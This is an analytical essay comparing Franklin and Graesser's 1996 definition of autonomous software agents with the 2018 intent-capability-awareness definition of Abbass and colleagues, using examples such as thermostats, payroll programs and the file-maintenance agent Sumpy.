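# Defining autonomy in software agents: goals, awareness, capability and persistence

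## The two definitions and the question they answer

In computer science, an agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts on it. An autonomous agent does so under its own direction and in pursuit of goals, though researchers have never agreed on what "its own direction" means. The difficulty is greatest with software agents, because nearly every program takes input and produces output, and it is hard to say why only a few programs should count as agents.

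Two definitions of autonomy describe how an autonomous agent works. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted to separate agents from other programs. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, wanted an account of autonomy general enough to introduce a 21-chapter book. Neither definition is based on how seldom a person steps in, which is the more familiar meaning of autonomy and the one behind the levels of driving automation.

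### Agents and environments

The environment is everything outside the agent that it can perceive or affect. A robot vacuum cleaner's environment is the floor, which it perceives with bump sensors and acts on with wheels and a brush. A software agent's environment is a file system, a database or a network, and its sensors and effectors (the parts that act) are commands. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), an early survey of the field, gives the example of a "softbot", or software robot, in the Unix operating system. The command that reports the current directory is a sensor, and the command that moves a file is an effector. Perceiving here means only that the state of the environment reaches the system and can affect what it does next, which doesn't imply consciousness.

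Researchers used this vocabulary partly to mark a break with older AI. In *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes (1994) described the older systems, such as programs for medical diagnosis, as closed. A human operator noticed a problem, described it in symbols the program could handle, received an answer in symbols and carried it out. An agent's sensors and actuators connect it directly to the problem, its surroundings may change while it computes, and it has to work out for itself which problem comes next. Maes called an agent autonomous if it decides for itself how to get from sensor data to motor commands to serve its goals.

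### Automation and autonomy

Automation means carrying out a predetermined procedure under conditions known in advance. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) gives an aircraft autopilot as an example, and counts most of what people meet in their cars, homes and factories as automation too. The procedure can be elaborate, as when a production line switches between sets of rules for different products, but engineers wrote all of those rules beforehand for the inputs they expected. The paper defines an autonomous system as one that reaches a goal without outside input while keeping to whatever rules or laws limit its behaviour. Cummings (2019), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, distinguished the two by the data they handle. Automated systems apply repeatable rules to unambiguous readings, while autonomous ones take in data from an unstructured world, generate alternatives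 and decide under uncertainty.

The 2018 book also uses uncertainty to distinguish autonomy from automation. Abbass and colleagues wrote in introducing its third part that where there is no uncertainty, "relatively straightforward automation will do". *Trust and Safety* (2021) cites the book for the view that autonomy arguably exists only under uncertainty. It lists three kinds of uncertainty for robots: the same action may have different results on different occasions, sensors show only part of the scene and make errors, and the robot may lack information about its surroundings and how they change.

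Darryn Reid set a stricter standard in the last chapter of the volume that Abbass and colleagues edited. He drew on the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are measurable, from uncertainty, where even the odds can't be measured beforehand. Reid considered the ability to deal with this kind of uncertainty central to autonomy. By that standard, many commercial systems that their owners call autonomous may not be, because they work only in tightly constrained and therefore predictable circumstances.

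It is hard to separate automatic from autonomous in simple devices. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, in its *Body of Knowledge definitions*, classes a kettle that switches itself off at the boil as automatic, but concedes that the boundary is not sharp. Franklin and Graesser accepted a thermostat, which is hardly more sophisticated than the kettle, as an autonomous agent. Their definition allows this because it has no condition of uncertainty. The definition by Abbass and colleagues has no such condition in its wording either. The remark about automation comes six pages later, where it describes how the contributors to the third part mostly understand autonomy.

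### The dispute over software agents

By the mid-1990s "agent" was a fashionable word. Wooldridge and Jennings reported a British newspaper's prediction that agent-based computing would be the next significant breakthrough in software, and a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the industry would be worth about $3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. They also repeated a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed the rest of AI. Wooldridge and Jennings did not think researchers needed a shared definition as long as they were building useful things, but they worried that "agent" would become a "noise" term, open to any use. Some usage was already close to that. Genesereth and Ketchpel, whom they quoted, said an agent could be as simple as a subroutine, a small piece of code that a larger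 program calls.

Franklin and Graesser started from the same problem. Their paper opens with an objection they kept hearing from colleagues, that autonomous agents as they explained them sounded just like computer programs. In response, they collected and discussed ten definitions, along with the list of frequently asked questions from a software agents mailing list, whose compilers declined to offer an authoritative definition. Some of the ten had almost nothing in common. A developer at MIT defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information, while another author required action in the real world, which excludes all software. Three of the others come up often in later work.

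Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in a 1995 textbook that almost 200 colleges and universities adopted that year, defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that the definition depends on what counts as an environment. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, and reading input counts as sensing and writing output as acting, then every program is an agent. The objection is fair if the definition is taken as a test, but Russell and Norvig meant the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems. They denied that it divides the world into agents and non-agents, in a passage that Franklin and Graesser themselves quote.

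Pattie Maes, at MIT's Media Lab, gave a more restrictive definition in *Artificial life meets entertainment* (1995). Maes defined autonomous agents as computational systems that "inhabit some complex, dynamic environment", perceive it, act autonomously in it, and thereby achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. Franklin and Graesser considered the goals a crucial addition. They were less sure about the restriction on environments, since it might still admit a payroll program, their stock example of ordinary software. The definition also uses the word "autonomously", so readers have to go back to the 1994 paper to find out what the word adds.

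Wooldridge and Jennings gave a list of four properties:

- autonomy: agents work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and partly control their own actions and internal state;
- social ability: they communicate with other agents, and possibly with people, in some kind of agent language;
- reactivity: they respond in good time to changes in their environment;
- pro-activeness: they take the initiative in pursuing goals and do not merely respond.

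They called this the weak notion of agency and thought it fairly uncontentious. A stronger notion, common in AI, adds that designers conceive or build the system in terms of beliefs, intentions and other states more often attributed to people. Franklin and Graesser returned to the payroll program, now with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language, and asked whether it would count as an agent. They left the question open and concluded from the whole review that there was no general agreement on what an agent is or how agents differ from programs.

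### Describing the agent or counting the people

The first property on that list combines two conditions, and one can hold without the other. It requires that people not intervene, which depends on the people around the system, and that the system control its own actions and internal state, which depends on how it works.

Much of the later writing has adopted the definition of autonomy as independence from people. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy defines autonomy as the capability to make decisions free from human control. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) define it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on a scale adapted from driving automation, which begins with a system that can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge of it) dictates. They intend the grades to help decide where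 an agent needs oversight and what kind it needs.

Definitions based on independence from people are not much help in telling an agent from a program. An IBM white paper in Franklin and Graesser's collection described intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user with some degree of independence. Franklin and Graesser asked whether that would cover a payroll program that started itself on a certain day each month. Such a program ranks high on independence because it runs without human involvement, but it is still a payroll program. Conversely, a system may keep track of its surroundings and choose actions that serve its goals while its owner approves every one of them. Its independence is low, yet it perceives and chooses in the same way as it would without the owner's supervision.

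Many definitions mix the two. For example, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) combines a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and pursue objectives with the absence of direct outside guidance, particularly from human operators.

### The 1996 definition

Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, of the University of Memphis's Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote their paper for the Third International Workshop on Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages. They began with two everyday senses of "agent": one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They chose to define the first, since anyone who acts for another also acts. Lawyers mostly need the second sense, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, quotes Franklin and Graesser to show that computer scientists mean something different.

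They then asked what humans have in common with most other animals, some mobile robots, software agents and artificial-life creatures (simulated organisms in a computer's memory). They answered that an autonomous agent is "a system situated within and a part of an ...". "Effect" evidently means "affect", which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel print it when they quote the sentence. An agenda may consist of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that a designer built in.

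The sentence does not explain the word "autonomous". In the published version of the paper, Franklin and Graesser explained that autonomy needs no separate mention, because an agent that pursues its own agenda selects its own actions and therefore acts autonomously.

They knew the definition was broad. They wanted to define the widest class of autonomous agents first, so that others could add restrictions (mobile agents, learning agents and so on) and researchers might end up with names they could use without confusion. They expected a "mathematical style definition" of a real-world thing to fail in borderline cases. In the panel discussion after the talk, Charles Petrie pressed them for an operational version. The published text includes a first attempt, which describes an agent by its environment, senses, actions, drives and way of selecting actions.

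The definition is still cited. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it among seven key definitions of AI agents, along with several from 2023 and 2024. Recent papers also cite the older competing definitions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) begins its discussion of terms with Russell and Norvig, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists Wooldridge and Jennings alongside recent descriptions from companies such as Salesforce.

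### The 2018 definition

Hussein Abbass was at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, and Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid were at the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, which paid to make their book free to read. In the foreword, Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, wrote that Defence had sponsored the book to bring Australian work on trusted autonomous systems to a world-class standard. He also asked why the robots people had predicted over the past century had not appeared, and suggested that perhaps they could not cope with unpredictable surroundings, they were not smart enough, or people could not trust them. Abbass, Leu and Merrick had already conjectured in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) that lack of trust was the main obstacle.

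The definition opens the introductory chapter and is meant to help readers through contributions that range from the mathematics of ideal agents to military command and spacecraft. Autonomy concerns "an agent that acts in an environment", but it also requires "persistence (or resilience) to the hardships that the environment acts upon the agent". A system that destroyed itself with its first action would not qualify. The chapter defines action as "the utilisation of capability to achieve intent, given awareness", which comes from earlier work by Scholz and a colleague on military command and control.

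The paper calls intent, capability and awareness the action trinity. Intent is the set of future states the agent is trying to bring about. Awareness is what the agent takes the state of the world to be, and it may be wrong. A capability is "anything that changes the agent's awareness of the world", usually by changing the world. The agent chooses capabilities to reduce the gap between its awareness and its intent, which the paper calls the error. Suppose a program is meant to keep 20 percent of a disk free and finds only 5 percent free. The error is 15 percent of the disk, and compressing old files is a capability that reduces it.

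Abbass and colleagues call any entity that embodies the trinity and interacts with an environment from within it "an agent, or autonomy, or intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with their statement a few lines earlier that an agent can act in an environment and still not be autonomous because it lacks persistence. Franklin and Graesser also use "agent" to mean "autonomous agent", but they say that this is a shorthand.

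| Part | Franklin and Graesser | Abbass and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the environment | Within it and a part of it | Separate from it but existing within it |
| Perceiving | Senses the environment | Awareness: what the agent takes the state of the world to be |
| Acting | Acts on the environment | Capability: anything that changes awareness |
| Goals | Its own agenda | Intent |
| Effect of acting on later perceiving | A separate condition | Part of the meaning of capability |
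| Choosing between actions | Not in the definition | The gap between awareness and intent drives the choice |
| Time | Acts over time | Persists through hardship |

The two definitions differ most in how the agent chooses. Franklin and Graesser require an agenda but leave how an agent serves it to the description of each agent, whereas Abbass and colleagues give one rule for all agents. The definitions also differ in the role of time. An agent in a perfectly safe environment can meet the 1996 condition simply by continuing to run, but under the 2018 definition the environment is expected to do something that the agent has to withstand. The conflict in the first row is probably smaller than it looks, because both definitions place the agent inside the environment. Franklin and Graesser do so because the agent's actions help change the environment's state, while Abbass and colleagues also need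 a boundary across which hardships can reach the agent.

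## How Franklin and Graesser tell an agent from a program

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent by six conditions: it is situated in an environment and part of it, senses that environment, acts on it, does so over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts so as to affect what it senses later. A program that fails any of these conditions is not an autonomous agent. Some of the conditions exclude many programs, while others exclude almost none.

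### The conditions one by one

The requirement that an agent be situated in an environment excludes very little, since every running program is at least inside a computer. It matters because it makes agency relative to the environment. Franklin and Graesser give the example of a robot with only visual sensors, which may be an agent in a lit room but is not one in the dark. Anyone who asks whether a system is an agent therefore has to specify the environment. That environment can be very small. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) describes a thermostat's environment as a single variable, the temperature.

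A program that prints the digits of pi fails the sensing condition because nothing in its surroundings affects what it does. A robot with only visual sensors also fails it in the dark, but would pass if it had bump sensors too.

Acting is harder to define. Franklin wrote that an action changes the state of an environment, but that not every change is an action, since a planet moves without acting. In his account, a carpenter, a driver and the user of a payroll program all act, while the hammer, the car and the program are only instruments. He said that a thermostat does act, but gave no reason for treating it differently from the payroll program, though a householder sets one much as a clerk starts the other. He added that only autonomous agents produce actions in this sense, which makes the account circular, because the definition of an autonomous agent already contains the word "acts".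 In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde found this fault in most of the definitions they reviewed, including Franklin and Graesser's. They argued that a definition of agency should not presuppose action, because explaining one is much the same job as explaining the other.

Franklin and Graesser require an agent to act over time, which excludes programs that do one job and stop. A payroll program "runs once and then goes into a coma" until somebody calls it again, whereas a software agent, once started, typically keeps running until it decides to stop.

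The agenda can be very modest. Franklin credited the thermostat with a single drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and said that stating such a drive just describes a causal mechanism inside the device. More elaborate programs represent their drives explicitly. Virtual Mattie, a clerical program that announces seminars by email, has about six. But if a drive can be just a mechanism that works in a certain way, it is easy to find one in almost any program. A payroll program could have a drive to pay people correctly. Franklin and Graesser never use the agenda condition to exclude an ordinary program, and what makes an agenda the agent's own is a separate problem.

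### Why ordinary programs fail

Franklin and Graesser argued that a payroll program is not an agent because its output would not normally affect what it senses later and because it does not run continuously. They thought one or both of these reasons would exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly anyone defined the environment.

A programmer can easily make an ordinary program run continuously. A payroll program placed inside a loop that waits for the end of each month will never stop running, and many ordinary programs, such as weather simulations, already run for weeks. The requirement that a program's actions affect what it senses later is much harder to meet with such a trick, so it is mainly this requirement that separates agents from programs.

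The old Unix program xbiff shows the difference the last condition makes. It displays a mailbox and raises the flag when new mail arrives. According to *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007), Jennings and Wooldridge were willing to count thermostats and background programs like xbiff as autonomous agents. Xbiff runs continuously, senses the mail file, acts on the screen and serves a purpose. It meets the first five conditions of Franklin and Graesser's definition but fails the last, because raising the flag does nothing to the mail file.

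The operational description that Franklin and Graesser added to the published paper lets us state the clause about later sensing more exactly. They treated the environment as a dynamical system, meaning a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. Let E(t) be the state of the environment at time t, written as a list of values. The agent's actions cause some of the changes to this list. The agent senses part of the list, so what it senses at time t is a projection, π(E(t)). Franklin and Graesser did not write the clause in this notation, but it would require that an action at time t can affect π(E(t + k)) for some later time t + k. The agent has to change something it senses, or something that influences what it senses.

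A thermostat reads one value, the temperature, and also changes it. A simple payroll program reads hours worked and rates of pay and writes payslips and bank transfers, but nothing it writes affects what it reads.

Franklin and Graesser's two spell checkers are less clear-cut. They said that a spell checker a writer runs on request is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. One that corrects text as the writer types "might well be" an agent, even though the task is the same. Continuity clearly separates the two, but later sensing does not, because the checker that runs on request also changes the text and will read its own corrections if the writer runs it again.

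Real payroll programs often read their own earlier output too. Suppose the tax year starts in January and income tax is 20 percent of annual earnings above 12,000. To track how much each employee has earned so far, the program writes a running total to a file every month and reads it back the next month. An employee who earns 3,000 a month pays no tax from January to April and 600 in May. The program deducts the 600 because of the total it wrote in April. If it also runs continuously, waiting for the end of each month, it seems to meet every condition, even without a broader definition of its environment.

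Accepting this result would bring many ordinary programs close to qualifying as agents, including any word processor that saves its user's settings and reads them the next day. Franklin and Graesser could still accept it, since they said only that a payroll program's output would not "normally" affect its later sensing. But it seems better to emphasize the words "so as to" in their definition. A thermostat turns on the heating to change the temperature it reads, whereas the payroll program keeps its running total to get the tax right and never acts to bring the total to a particular value.

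Franklin's later explanation of the clause supports this interpretation. He described it as a requirement of "structural coupling", a term from theoretical biology, and took it to mean that the agent senses the parts of its environment relevant to its needs and can act to meet them. A program does not satisfy that requirement just because some of its output later turns up as input.

The same interpretation deals with effects that pass through people. An employee who finds a mistake on a payslip will complain, and the correction will reach the payroll program as new input, but the program did not issue the payslip to get a correction. Virtual Mattie, which senses only incoming email, writes to seminar organisers to get details it needs, so its messages are meant to affect what it senses later.

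This saves the definition but makes it harder to apply. If "so as to" refers to a purpose, applying the clause requires knowing what the program is acting for, as well as which outputs return as inputs. That purpose depends on the program's agenda, and the agenda condition excluded almost nothing.

### Sumpy

Franklin and Graesser's main example of a real software agent is Sumpy, which maintains a Unix file system. Hongjun Song built it with Franklin and a colleague at Memphis. *Control Structures for Software Agents* (Song, 1997) describes its job as making better use of disk space. Sumpy wanders from directory to directory, compressing some files and backing up others, and sleeps when the computer is busy.

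Sumpy easily meets the conditions. Its environment is the file system, which it senses and acts on by issuing commands, as the Unix softbot does. It runs continuously. After it compresses a file, the next directory listing shows the compressed file, which is the result Sumpy acted to produce.

Sumpy uses a subsumption architecture, a design that the roboticist Rodney Brooks developed for mobile robots. The control system is a stack of layers. Each layer connects sensing to action for one task and can suppress the layers below it. Sumpy has four layers, named Wanderer, Compressor, Back-Up and Sleepy. Song reported that a programmer could add a new maintenance task without modifying the existing layers. One layer uses fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true.

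Franklin and Graesser counted each of the four layers as an agent. Each has its own access to the sensing and acting commands and its own simple agenda, runs continuously, and affects what it senses next. Wanderer affects what it senses just by moving to another directory, which contains different files. Sumpy is therefore both one agent and a system of four agents. The four hardly communicate, except that each has access to whatever the others sense.

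Franklin and Graesser considered Wanderer autonomous even though Compressor can suppress it. They argued that a person in a lift or in jail has lost some freedom of movement but is still autonomous, and that any environment limits what an agent can do. Wanderer's environment includes the other layers.

The parts of an agent are not always agents themselves. Subroutines usually fail to qualify for the same reasons that ordinary programs do. Some layered designs don't divide into agents because only the lowest layer senses and only the highest acts. Franklin and Graesser suspected that many of the "mental agents" in Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, each of which does something too simple to need thought, would not meet all their criteria. Wanderer is not much more sophisticated than these, but it has its own senses and actions.

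### Properties and kinds of agent

Franklin and Graesser defined a very wide class of agents, then listed properties for dividing it into smaller classes. They took most of these properties from the definitions they had reviewed.

| Property | Meaning | Which agents have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | Responds in good time to changes in the environment | All |
| Autonomous | Controls its own actions | All |
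| Goal-oriented | Does not simply act in response to the environment | All |
| Temporally continuous | Runs continuously | All |
| Communicative | Communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | Some |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour because of past experience | Some |
| Mobile | Can move itself from one machine to another | Some |
| Flexible | Does not follow a script | Some |
| Character | Has a believable personality and emotional state | Some |

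Franklin and Graesser warned that the four universal properties together are not equivalent to their definition. They did not say what is missing, but none of the four covers what the agent senses later. The xbiff program arguably meets all four at least as well as a thermostat does.

The third property, being goal-oriented, also fits badly with Franklin and Graesser's favourite borderline case, the thermostat. If being goal-oriented means not simply acting in response to the environment, a thermostat appears to lack the property, because it only responds to the temperature. Yet they held that every agent is goal-oriented and that a thermostat is an agent. They could reply that a thermostat responds to the temperature in relation to a setting, so that at 19 degrees it turns the heating on if the setting is 21 and leaves it off if the setting is 17. That is a reasonable sense of "goal-oriented",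 but it is much weaker than the initiative that Wooldridge and Jennings meant by "pro-activeness", which the table lists as another name for the same property.

The five optional properties allow 32 combinations, and each combination defines a class. Mobile learning agents, for example, are a subclass of mobile agents. Franklin and Graesser compared this with topology, where mathematicians define a topological space very generally and then study narrower classes by adding conditions. The scheme also let them treat the rival definitions collected at the start of their paper as descriptions of different kinds of agent. Wooldridge and Jennings had defined communicative agents, and IBM's white paper had defined agents for specific tasks.

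Franklin and Graesser also proposed a taxonomy modelled on biological classification. Its kingdoms are biological, robotic and computational agents. Computational agents divide into software agents and artificial-life agents, and software agents divide into task-specific agents (such as Sumpy), entertainment agents and computer viruses. Their example of an entertainment agent is Julia, a program that wandered around an online text-based world and chatted to the people in it.

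Viruses belong in the taxonomy because the definition does not require an agent to work for anyone's benefit. A virus finds files and copies itself into them, which changes what it will find the next time it looks. It would not be an agent in the everyday sense of someone who acts for another with permission. Franklin and Graesser did not check viruses against the conditions, though, and some may not meet the continuity condition. A virus that runs only when somebody opens an infected program, and stops once it has made a copy, is inactive most of the time, like the payroll program.

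The taxonomy is the weakest part of the paper. Franklin and Graesser called its three kingdoms natural kinds because people in every culture, and even very young children, distinguish living things from artefacts and abstract concepts. Evidence about how people classify things does little to show that software agents and artificial-life creatures belong together. The lowest level is also divided inconsistently, since the first two classes depend on what an agent is for and the third mostly on how it spreads. *Agents or Programs* (2009), a post on Paul Baxter's blog, called the definition useful as a basic guide to discussion, but objected that the categories were chosen arbitrarily and that the taxonomy did not seem to solve anything. Franklin and Graesser claimed only to have made a beginning, and said that other classifications might suit other purposes.

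### Whether the definition is too broad

Franklin and Graesser's definition makes a thermostat an autonomous agent, which invites the objection that it misses what people mean by the phrase. They accepted the example, writing that a thermostat satisfies all the requirements, "as does a bacterium", and that strange things sometimes happen at the extremes. They also agreed that the class was too large to be useful until someone narrowed it by adding properties.

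The reply is a good one for thermostats. A general category is supposed to have simple members, and nobody rejects the concept of an animal because it includes sponges. An ordinary thermostat also isn't a program, so it doesn't show that the definition fails at its original task of separating agents from programs.

Many programs work like thermostats. When a computer sends data over the internet, part of its operating system watches for signs of lost packets. If it detects any, it sends data more slowly to reduce further losses, and it keeps monitoring and adjusting for as long as the connection lasts. This routine meets all six conditions, and a modern computer runs many others like it. In practice, the definition separates programs that work in a feedback loop from those that don't. The distinction is real, and it excludes the payroll program, as expected. But engineers already called this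 "feedback control", and the colleagues who asked how agents differ from programs probably expected something more.

The comparison with topology doesn't remove the difficulty. The general definition of a topological space is valuable because mathematicians have proved a great deal about all topological spaces, and more about the narrower classes. Franklin and Graesser proved nothing about agents in general. They made the more modest claim that their definition gives designers a checklist of features and researchers a shared vocabulary.

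Later critics have tried to raise the minimum requirements for an agent in different ways. Sanchis objected that Franklin and Graesser, like Jennings and Wooldridge, treat autonomy as a property of the whole agent. Even people do not control all of their internal states and actions, so Sanchis defined autonomy with regard to a single attribute, such as mobility. An agent is autonomous in that attribute if it can choose between several ways of using it, the choice is not wholly deterministic, and the agent can change its choice while running. Sanchis built an agent that travelled around a network of Linux computers collecting the names of logged-in users. At each step a deterministic rule selected a route, and a random draw then determined whether the agent kept that route, jumped to a random computer instead, or stopped. Without the random part, Sanchis wrote, the agent would be "a simple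 program". This definition excludes the thermostat, but the reason is unconvincing, because making a thermostat occasionally ignore its setting at random would make it work less well without making it more of an agent.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) requires an agent to have at least five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback, and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation. A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira accepts that feedback can make a machine goal-directed, but points out that it only regulates behaviour once a target is active. It does not explain which of several goals should count now, or whether the system should act at all. A thermostat would presumably fail, because it has one target and nothing to weigh it against. But Ferreira requires each element to be present only "at least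 in part", so some cases are likely to remain borderline.

Barandiaran and colleagues are stricter still. They require that a system define its own individuality, actively cause its interaction with the environment, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three requirements. It produces and repairs the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and swimming helps to keep it alive. A cell that merely takes in water by osmosis fails because it does not drive the process, and a person with Parkinson's tremors fails because the movements follow no norm. A thermostat would also fail, since its maker decided where the device ends and what it should do. Franklin and Graesser had put both the thermostat and the bacterium at the bottom of their scale, and this definition gives a principled reason to separate them. It doesn't restrict agency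 to living things, but it would exclude Sumpy and nearly all other existing software, so it is little help in deciding which programs are agents.

Each of these proposals excludes the thermostat by requiring something harder to check than feedback. Franklin and Graesser's definition is broad partly because a person can apply its conditions by looking at what a program reads, what it writes and how long it runs, although this is harder for cases like the payroll program with running totals.

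### A tool of analysis or a division of the world

Russell and Norvig avoided the problem by treating "agent" as a tool of analysis. Their definition depends on the phrase "can be viewed as", which appears in both the 1995 and 2020 versions that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* prints side by side. On this view, calling a thermostat an agent is a choice about how to describe it, so nobody needs to decide whether it really is one. The description may be useful to someone designing a heating system but not to someone repairing a broken switch.

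Franklin and Graesser had some sympathy with this, since they thought that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. Near the end of the paper, they considered a hard case, a group of scheduling agents that disbands after its task. They cited Russell and Norvig again and said that the question was what is useful in communicating about agents, not what is true or false. Yet they concluded that their definition allows "a clear distinction" between a software agent and an arbitrary program, which is hard to reconcile with that view without qualification.

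They can be partly reconciled. An observer has to choose the environment, and often also where the system ends, as the case of Sumpy and its four parts shows. Once the observer has made those choices, whether the system's actions affect what it senses later is a question of fact. Describing a robot in a dark room as an agent, however useful, does not make it able to see. The definition therefore leaves the observer some choice, but less than Russell and Norvig's does. In the payroll case, the program's output returns to it if the observer counts the file of running totals as part of the environment, but not if the observer counts the file as the program's own memory.

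Researchers who need a general framework more than a way to separate agents from programs have tended to prefer a looser definition. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) reviews the definitions Franklin and Graesser collected and quotes their own, but adopts a version of Russell and Norvig's that adds "(or anybody)" after "anything".

### What later writers kept

Many others adopted the 1996 definition, usually as a starting point. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) calls it the classical definition and builds on it a formal model that first represents the environment as a set of possible states. In *OntoLogX*, Cotti, Drago and colleagues (2025) use the definition, including its clause about later sensing, to introduce an agent that runs on a language model.

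*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a NATO research workshop, describes a minimal software agent for defending networks. It calls Franklin and Graesser's definition "convincing" and bases the first four points of its own definition on it. These cover the agent's tie to its environment, its sensors and actuators, its goal, and its continuity over time. The report then adds requirements, including that the agent can learn and can change its model of the world. These additions narrow Franklin and Graesser's broad class of agents for a particular purpose, as the two had hoped others would do. The four borrowed points are the conditions easiest to turn into a specification, but none requires the agent to act so as to affect what it senses later.

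The roboticists Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022) make a similar selection in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*. They quote the definition, observe that it covers a thermostat as well as a sophisticated cognitive agent, and regard reactivity, autonomy, goal orientation and temporal continuity as more suitable for an operational definition. These are the four universal properties from the table, which Franklin and Graesser had said were not equivalent to their definition. The four properties leave out the requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. The omission probably does little harm in robotics, because a robot that moves almost always changes what its sensors pick up. But a program can run for years without its output ever affecting its input, so for software the omission removes the condition that excluded most programs.

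Franklin and Graesser noted that "reactive" can, in one sense, describe a system that acts without consulting an internal model, and they explicitly allowed agents that are purely reactive in that sense, such as a thermostat. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call Franklin and Graesser's paper "groundbreaking" but credit it with characteristics that distinguish reactive programs from genuine agents, which is not the distinction it makes.

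## Intent, capability and awareness as the parts of action

Abbass and colleagues took the trinity of intent, capability and awareness from research on military command. The 2005 version of that research included a formula for choosing a course of action, which their 2018 chapter leaves out. Without the formula, the definition of action does not determine whether an agent should reduce the gap between awareness and intent as much as it can now, or plan ahead to keep the gap small over a longer period.

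### From military command to autonomy

In the 1990s Dale Lambert, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, developed a software agent called ATTITUDE to manage the radar on an early-warning aircraft. He programmed it in terms of beliefs, desires and expectations, and described it in a 1999 paper on advisers for situation awareness. Lambert and Scholz traced the action trinity to that paper in *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare* (2005), but they said only that it "in effect suggests" the idea, so the definition's present wording may date from 2005. In another 1999 paper, Lambert proposed giving every ship, aircraft and missile some ability to make command decisions, so that an enemy could not disable a force by destroying its headquarters.

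Lambert and Scholz used the trinity in a dispute about network-centric warfare, an American military doctrine. Its supporters held that better networks would give forces a shared awareness of the situation, which would let units coordinate themselves and make the forces far more effective. Darryn Reid, later a co-author of the 2018 chapter, and a colleague had argued that the doctrine rested on a flawed theory of knowledge. Lambert and Scholz tried to reconcile the two sides, and the trinity helped them see that the doctrine covered awareness and capability at length but hardly mentioned what the forces were trying to achieve.

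Lambert and Scholz returned to the subject in a journal article, *Ubiquitous command and control* (2007), which presents eight principles for combining human decision-makers with automated ones. Abbass and colleagues cite this article for their definition of action.

The 2018 version by Abbass and colleagues applies to any agent, whereas the 2005 definition described "(military) action", mostly by people and organisations. Abbass and colleagues dropped the formula and its timeline, and added that an entity must embody the trinity inside an environment and persist through hardship. The 2005 definition of action has no condition of persistence, although Lambert and Scholz did want their command systems to keep working while an enemy destroyed parts of them.

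### What the three terms cover

In the 2005 version, an agent's intent consists of future states, each with a time attached, so an agent may intend one thing for this evening and another for next week.

Lambert and Scholz understood awareness broadly. They cited Endsley's account of situation awareness, which includes perceiving nearby things, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen to them soon. They complained that military displays of dots on a map help only with perception. For a program that looks after a disk, perception might mean reading that the disk is 80 percent full, understanding would include recognising that tonight's backup won't fit, and projection might mean estimating that the disk will be full by Friday.

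Capability is the most unusual of the three terms. SEBoK's *Capability (glossary)*, part of a systems engineering reference work, gives a 2009 US Department of Defense definition, the ability to achieve a desired effect under specified standards and conditions. Lambert and Scholz defined a capability option as anything with the capacity to change one's awareness of the world, typically by changing the world. They said military writers often restrict the term to equipment. Their own definition includes a frigate, but also a standard operating procedure and potentially their own paper.

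They compared capabilities to tools in a toolbox, where each tool is a capability element. An element becomes an option when it could achieve what the agent intends in the present situation, and action is the use of that option. For example, a patrol boat is an option for warning off illegal fishing boats, and a financial management system is an option for monitoring the cost of an operation. A tool can also be used for something it wasn't designed for, as when a shoe or a rock that is hard enough serves as a hammer.

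The financial system shows why the definition refers to awareness, because the system only tells the user what the operation costs and does not change the operation itself. More generally, an agent that compares its intent with its awareness can rank its options only by how it expects them to affect its awareness. Compressing files and checking how full the disk is both affect its awareness, so both count as capabilities. Altering the disk reading would also count, which is less desirable.

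Looking something up rarely reduces the expected gap by itself. Suppose a program intends the disk to be 60 percent full tonight, but its last reading is old and the disk is equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent full. The expected gap is 20 points. If the program checks, it will find a gap of either 10 or 30, so the expected gap is still 20. Now suppose it can run either a light clean-up, which frees 10 points, or a thorough one, which frees 30. If it chooses without checking, either clean-up has an even chance of missing the target by 20 points, so the expected gap is 10. If it checks first, it can pick the clean-up that closes the gap completely. Checking therefore reduces the expected gap by 10 points, but an agent can only work this out if it also considers its next action.

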